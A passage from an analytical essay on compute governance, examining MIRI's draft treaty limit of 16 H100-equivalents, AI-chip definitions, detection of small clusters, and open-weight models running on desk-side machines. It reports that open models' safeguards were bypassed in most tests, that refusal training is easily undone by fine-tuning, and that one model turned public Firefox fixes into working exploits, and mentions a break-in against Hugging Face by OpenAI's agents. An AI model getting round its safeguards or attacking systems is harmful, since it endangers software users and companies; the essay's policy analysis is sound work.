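It is unclear whether that threshold applies to each chip or each order. If it applies to each chip, the DGX Station is the only desk-side machine whose sales a government would track. If it applies to each order, the government would also track orders of at least two RTX Pro 6000s, three RTX 5090s, seven M5 Ultra Mac Studios or eight Sparks. Scher and colleagues considered registering all such chips and sales but decided against it, partly because they expect few loose chips to remain once countries have catalogued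 the covered clusters.

Another article seems to contradict this tolerance for loose chips by requiring authorities to track every newly made AI chip from the factory until someone installs it in a declared cluster. If the M5 Ultra counts as an AI chip, buyers could not take a new Mac Studio home.

How the limits apply therefore depends largely on the definition of an AI chip, and the draft leaves the precise definition to an annex. Its provisional definition covers chips designed primarily for AI, including graphics processors, and possibly other hardware that people can repurpose. According to the commentary, the treaty relies on total computing power because no "bright line" separates AI chips from others. But according to the commentary on chip production, AI chips are easy to recognize by their large HBM capacity and their matrix-multiplication units. The M5 Ultra and the RTX 5090 meet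 only the second of these criteria, because they have matrix-multiplication units but no HBM.

In his talk, Scher said that gaming cards weren't the target, but the definitions don't exempt them. The Coalition Technical Body, which would administer the treaty, would set the exact boundary, subject to vetoes by the United States and China.

There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, since chips change every year and a definition fixed in a treaty would soon be out of date. In urgent cases, the body's director could change the cluster limit immediately for up to thirty days. But a government that signed the treaty wouldn't know which consumer products it had agreed to control, and a lower limit could make someone's legal cluster too large overnight.

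### Is the limit too low or too high?

The limit looks very low compared with current training runs. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would need about 1,000 years to perform Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ training operations. They also couldn't hold a leading model during training, because their combined 1,280GB of memory is enough for only about 80 billion parameters by the usual method. Even if training became ten times as efficient, 64 H100s would need 25 years to match Grok 4. A critic could reasonably ask why a university should have to give up a cluster of that size.

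MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that the world should stop well short of today's largest runs, because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. It compares the situation to driving toward a cliff in fog. It also expects training methods to improve before any treaty takes effect, so that 10²⁴ operations would by then produce a better model than they do now. How convincing this is depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, and someone who considers the danger remote will find the limit far too strict.

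The opposite objection is that 16 H100-equivalents will soon be too many. Scher and colleagues (2026), in a conference version of the proposal, cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same protection, the limit would have to fall just as fast:

limit after *t* years = 16 ÷ 3ᵗ H100-equivalents

After three years it would be 0.6, slightly more than one RTX Pro 6000. After about four and a half years, a single DGX Spark would exceed it. The decline could also come in jumps. The same paper cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

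The authors accept that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if this trend continues. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and consider it morally undesirable to try. They propose restricting the research that makes training more efficient instead. The hardware limit can stay above consumer machines only as long as those restrictions work.

The first version of those restrictions applied directly to desk-side machines. *Article VIII*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers, would have restricted "training methods optimized for use on widely available or consumer hardware". An international body would have decided which research on these methods to ban and which to allow under supervision. The wording would have covered Schultheis and Alistarh's work on training models with gaming cards, even though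 their models were small.

The current text is narrower. It restricts decentralized methods that would make superintelligence possible outside monitored facilities, and methods designed specifically to evade the training thresholds. It also restricts more efficient general training methods and better AI chips. The commentary says the restrictions might later have to cover research into consumer hardware that can train AI efficiently. A company like Apple could then need permission to speed up the matrix arithmetic in its graphics processors.

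### Finding small clusters

A limit of 16 H100-equivalents is far below what satellites can detect. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that authorities could find most data centers with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, unless someone hid them. A data center of that size draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a fairly small building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. At 100, everything fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

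Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of software that detects data centers in satellite images. It found every one above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all the smaller ones. Electricity records don't help much either, because millions of businesses use as much power as a cluster of 100 H100s. Their study leaves out consumer graphics cards, which would be even harder to find. Three Mac Studios draw at most 1.4 kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle.

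MIRI's researchers expect the search to take time. The table combines their schedule for registering clusters with their ratings of two methods of searching within a country.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | All such clusters registered by | Satellite and aerial images | Sales records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | day 1 | very useful | very useful |
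| 10,000 | 28 hours | day 1 | very useful | very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 | somewhat useful | very useful |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 | – | somewhat useful |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 | – | somewhat useful |
| 1 | 32 years | never | – | – |

Authorities would find clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or fewer at about the time those clusters could complete a banned training run. This timeline conflicts with the treaty text, which gives countries 120 days to locate and consolidate every covered cluster. MIRI concedes in its post on thresholds that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably.

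The paper argues in its defense that most AI chips are in a few large data centers, which authorities could secure within days. For the rest, it relies on mandatory reporting, payments to owners who hand over their chips, undercover sales and whistleblowers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) argues for tracking chips instead of looking for buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) suggests that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could work even for relatively small clusters.

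These methods suit data-center chips better than desk-side machines. Nvidia sells H100s mostly to companies through a limited number of server makers, whereas anyone can buy a Mac Studio in a shop and resell it online. A company's secret cluster also needs technicians, any of whom might report it, while one person with a dozen machines at home has no employees who could do so.

The most skeptical view is that the whole approach is unrealistic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a scholar named Mueller, who argues that computing for AI is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control over all networked computers. MIRI's draft avoids this by leaving small clusters unregulated, which works only as long as they can't train anything dangerous.

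### Thresholds on the model instead of the machine

Several laws regulate AI models by the number of operations used to train them rather than by the hardware. Rahman summarizes three. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish safety information and report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million. A US executive order, since revoked, also used 10²⁶ but set a threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

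The table compares these laws with the MIRI draft and three other proposals from Koopmanschap and Barten's survey: *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues. Supervision can mean reporting, licensing or inspection. The conversions into H100-equivalents assume 16-bit arithmetic.

| Law or proposal | Training supervised above | Training banned above | Hardware supervised above | Hardware banned above |
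|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | – | – | – |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | – | – | – |
| US executive order (revoked) | 10²⁶ | – | about 100,000 H100-equivalents | – |
| MIRI draft | 10²² | 10²⁴ | 16 H100-equivalents | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | about 100 | about 10,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | about 1,000 | about 100,000 |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | – | 10²⁵ | – | – |

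MIRI's hardware limit is about a sixth of the next lowest, which is the 100 H100-equivalents in *A Narrow Path*. Someone could keep about 800 DGX Sparks in one place without exceeding 100 H100-equivalents, so the proposals other than MIRI's would hardly ever affect someone with machines at a desk.

A training threshold suits owners of desk-side machines even better. It applies to a Mac and a B300 in the same way, so no one has to define an AI chip, measure a link or decide whether unified memory counts. One Spark would need about 2,500 years to reach the European threshold, so its owner can ignore the law without checking anything. The threshold doesn't become stricter when Apple releases a faster chip, and it gives authorities no reason to inspect private computers.

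Training thresholds can become outdated too. Pistillo and colleagues warn that better algorithms could greatly reduce the computation an advanced model needs, and that the amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to risk. They recommend using a threshold to trigger closer scrutiny and having a procedure for updating it. The final version of California's earlier bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a new model only if the computation for training it also cost more than $100 million. This condition would have kept small developers from gradually coming under the law as computing became cheaper.

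The main weakness of these laws is that they depend on developers to report their training runs honestly. That may be enough for large companies, which announce their models and have many employees who could expose a false report. Two rival governments that suspect each other of secret training would want to check the chips directly, so they would need a hardware limit like MIRI's and would have to decide which machines it covers.

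## What a rule that exempts desk-side machines leaves out

Almost every law and treaty proposal on AI computing would not cover a person with one or two desk-side machines. How much this leaves out depends on how good a model that person can run and how much of the world's computing power is outside data centers.

### The lag on a single graphics card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models that fit on one RTX 5090 gaming card performed as well as the best models of any kind had 6 to 12 months earlier. It calculated that the card can hold a model of up to about 40 billion parameters, assuming 4-bit parameters, a cache for 8,000 tokens and some memory for the system. It then fitted one trend line to the scores of the best models that a top gaming card could hold and another to the scores of the best models of any kind, and measured the average time between the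 lines.

The lag was between 6.3 and 7.4 months on three measures that use test questions, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. One of the three test-based measures partly consists of the other two. On LM Arena, the small models were improving by 125 points a year, compared with 80 for the frontier.

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The estimate also assumes short texts. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, and the larger cache needed for answers of that length would leave room for only about 25 billion parameters.

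Newer scores from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, allow a rough update. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, released in February 2026, is small enough for the card and scores 144.9. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scores 147.3, so the small model was about ten months behind. Each score has a margin of error of several points, enough to change that estimate by months.

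The lag is shorter on a different index, where a model running on a single card was only five or six months behind. *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026) notes that this Alibaba model from August came within one point of GLM-5.2, a 753-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts GLM-5.2 about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March.

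Open models lag further behind on private tests, which developers can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models of any size 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. If Qwen3.8 27B's lag grows by as much on private tests, it is 9 or 10 months. The best guess for the lag on one card in late 2026 is therefore still between 5 months and a year.

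Small models also take longer to finish a task. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* reports that the model needs 28.8 minutes per task on the index's current, harder tests, at 64 tokens a second, while the median for comparable models is 15.6 minutes. A DGX Spark has to read about 15GB from memory for each token it generates with a model this size, which limits it to 19 tokens a second without speculative decoding. At that speed, the same task would take more than an hour and a half.

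### The lag of the largest open-weight models

Desk-side machines with more memory can hold better models. At 4.5 bits per parameter, GLM-5.2 takes about 424GB and fits on one 512GB Mac Studio. Amazon's Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters, needs two, and Kimi K3 needs four.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a closed model, which people can use only through its developer's service, first matched each open model's score. On December 3 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI's successor to Kimi K3. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so open models are probably further behind the best models that exist.

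Developers' own benchmarks tend to flatter their models. By DeepSeek's figures, its V4 Pro was about two months behind the frontier. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a lag of about eight months, using some tests that it hadn't published. Its method comes from school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θ and each task *j* a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

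*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

Fitting this formula to all the results puts every model on one scale. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a given task were more than twelve times as high. GPT-5.5 scored 96% to V4 Pro's 90% on a public science test, and 78% to 44% on CAISI's unpublished programming test.

Researchers have measured AI models' ability to attack computer systems more often than any other dangerous ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, combines several cyber benchmarks into one index. The latest result is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which used three new simulated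 networks with stronger defenses. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, five months before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The next table lists these estimates. The number of Macs is calculated at an assumed 4.5 bits per parameter, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is assumed to be as large as Kimi K3.

| Source and date (2026) | Open model | Ability tested | Lag in months | 512GB Macs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
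| yaroslavvb, June | GLM-5.2 | general | 3.4 | 1 |
| Epoch AI, May | best open models since January | general | 4 | – |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | general | 8 | 2 |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | general | 3 | probably 4 |
| Raschka, December | Amazon Ergo | general | 6 | 2 |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | cyber | 4 to 7 | 1 |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | cyber | 6 to 7 | – |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | cyber | about 5 | probably 4 |

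The lag on a desk-side machine is probably a little longer, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on data-center chips, while a Mac owner may have to use a compressed copy that performs somewhat worse.

### Misuse without a provider

A company that serves a model over the internet can watch for misuse, block requests, ban users and withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer loses these options permanently once it publishes the weights. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but anyone with the weights can often reverse that training easily.

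One person who removes a model's safeguards by fine-tuning can post the result for anyone to download, and it wouldn't stand out much among the many models already shared. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Hugging Face报告* (2026) that users of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, have built more than 170,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen series, presumably nearly all of them harmless.

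Some recent models hardly need modifying. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but government testers at UK AISI and CAISI found something similar in another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber work, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

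When someone runs such a model at home, no company is left that might notice misuse. Criminals seem to value this. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes specialized attack models that appeared on darknet forums early that year and were meant for private machines.

Renting computing power costs much less than buying it. AISI's longest simulated attacks used up to 100 million tokens each. At the developers' prices, AISI put the cost of such a run at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A 512GB Mac Studio costs $22,299, so only someone who wants to avoid a provider has much reason to buy one for this. A rule that covered the Mac would not affect people who rent.

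The Mac would also be slow. If a twentieth of the 100 million tokens are output, and the machine processes 1,000 input tokens a second and generates 40 output tokens a second, one run would take about two and a half days. AISI ran each model ten times on its main simulated network, and ten runs would take the Mac almost a month. Repeated attempts matter because success is still unreliable. Kimi K3 completed that 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, against a network with no active defenders.

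### What still takes a data center

Desk-side machines are still far too weak to train a frontier model, and the leading companies are spending more and more on computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Running a very large number of copies requires a data center too. With batching, a server with eight B300s can do the work of about a thousand Mac Studios. A million simultaneous copies of a model like DeepSeek-V3, enough to do the work of a huge staff of researchers or hackers, would take a thousand such servers or a million Macs. The Macs would cost $22 billion. The servers' chips alone would draw about 11 megawatts, enough that satellite searches could find the building.

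### How much computing power is exempt

Nobody publishes the figures needed to calculate this properly. Apple stopped reporting unit sales of its computers in 2018, and Nvidia doesn't say how many Sparks, workstation cards or gaming cards it sells. The machine counts in the next table are guesses, deliberately set high.

| Machine | Assumed number in use | H100-equivalents each | Total H100-equivalents |
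|---|---|---|---|
| Macs with an M5 Max or M5 Ultra | 2 million | about 0.1 | 200,000 |
| DGX Spark | 1 million | 0.13 | 130,000 |
| AMD Strix Halo | 1 million | about 0.09 | 90,000 |
| RTX Pro 6000 in workstations | 500,000 | 0.51 | 255,000 |
| All of the above | 4.5 million | – | about 675,000 |
| RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 | 8 million | about 0.37 | about 3 million |

Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is three times the total for the Macs, Sparks, Strix Halo machines and workstation cards in the table.

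The total in data centers has to be estimated from sales. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or by a factor of 1.257 per quarter. If that growth had always been steady and every chip were still in use, the installed total would be

latest quarter's sales ÷ (1 − 1/1.257) ≈ 4.9 × latest quarter's sales

Broadcom's TPUs alone imply a total of almost 10 million H100-equivalents. Other companies, especially Nvidia, also sell many chips. If TPUs made up a third of the quarter's sales, the total would be about 29 million.

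| Data-center total (H100-equivalents) | Share exempt without gaming cards | Share exempt with RTX 4090s and 5090s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 6% | 27% |
| 29 million | 2% | 11% |

The total in the first row is almost certainly too low, so a few percent is a reasonable estimate for desk-side machines other than gaming PCs, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Most of the uncertainty comes from the gaming cards, and the table leaves out tens of millions of cheaper cards that can't hold a large model.

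The exempt share would be much larger if measured by memory, which determines which machines can hold a model. At an average of 100GB each, the 4.5 million desk-side machines have 450 million GB. Data-center chips have very roughly 80GB per H100-equivalent, or 2.3 billion GB in total. The exempt machines therefore have about 16% of the combined total.

Countries also differ from the world average. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. On the larger estimate, China would have 2.9 million H100-equivalents in data centers. If a fifth of the top gaming cards were in China, they would add 600,000, about a fifth of the data-center total. An exemption for gaming cards would therefore matter more in China than in the United States.

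However, millions of people own these machines, and computing power spread among so many owners is much less useful than the same amount in one building.

### Is the exemption sound?

Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the best-known case for exemption in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that governments can regulate AI through hardware because frontier development takes large numbers of specialized chips, which few companies make and which are hard to hide. They recommend leaving small-scale computing out of such rules, partly to protect privacy, and periodically reviewing which hardware the rules cover.

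The 2026 figures mostly support the case for the exemption where training is concerned. Frontier spending is concentrated in a few companies, and desk-side machines probably hold only a small share of the world's computing power. But a finished model can still leave the data center. Once Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, use of the model no longer depended on who owned the chips that trained it. A government that wanted to prevent this would have to act before the release, for instance by regulating developers.

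Others object that efficiency gains steadily bring dangerous abilities below any fixed hardware limit. Epoch AI estimates that each year developers need about six times less training computation to reach the same capability. MIRI's researchers use a factor of three. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* goes as high as 60. If a training run would take a machine *Y* years today and efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, the run will fit into one year after

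ln(*Y*) ÷ ln(*g*) years

The next table applies this to a model as capable as Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. With the methods of that time, training it would take about 1,000 years on 16 H100s and 127,000 years on one DGX Spark.

| Efficiency gain per year | Until 16 H100s could train it in a year | Until one DGX Spark could |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 10.7 years |
| 6-fold | 3.9 years | 6.6 years |
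| 60-fold | 1.7 years | 2.9 years |

The table assumes that hardware stays the same, so the real dates could be earlier. They could also be later, because Epoch AI derived its factor from frontier models and the gains may not apply to small training runs. According to a comment on the LessWrong post, reasoning models also do more of their computation after training, so training computation no longer measures all the computation an ability requires. Qwen3.8 27B's half-hour tasks are an example.

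The objection has already proved right for running models. A 27-billion-parameter model took about two months to come within a point of a model 28 times its size on a major index. Thompson (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, finds that the price of a given benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year because of competition, better hardware and better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that any frontier ability will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

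In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown accept that abilities spread but draw a more hopeful conclusion. They argue that better efficiency has an access effect, which lets more people reach a given ability, and a performance effect, which lets everyone get more from the computing power they already have. Because of the performance effect, those with the most computing power still tend to reach new abilities first, and can look for dangers and help others prepare before those abilities spread.

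Something close to this happened in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts it about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capabilities. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic first gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In July Kimi K3 was still far behind. UK AISI and CAISI report that, given 41 known flaws in a browser component, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best models did so in about 20 cases. By the end of September, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had made strong cyber capabilities available to anyone who wanted them.

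The defenders therefore had a head start of about five months. It is hard to say whether that was enough, because finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until users install the fix, and the fix itself can help an attacker. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 took Firefox fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users and turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

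There is no sign so far of a wave of attacks on ordinary people. Epoch AI polled American adults in June and September and found no detectable rise in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. But the second poll came before the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, and a poll of individuals could miss attacks on companies.

Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against a break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues in the article that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do.

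The head start also depends on the leading company's choices. Anthropic held its model back and told defenders about it, but a company that released such a model openly on the first day would give defenders no head start. In August, The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models covered certain closed models and apparently no open ones.
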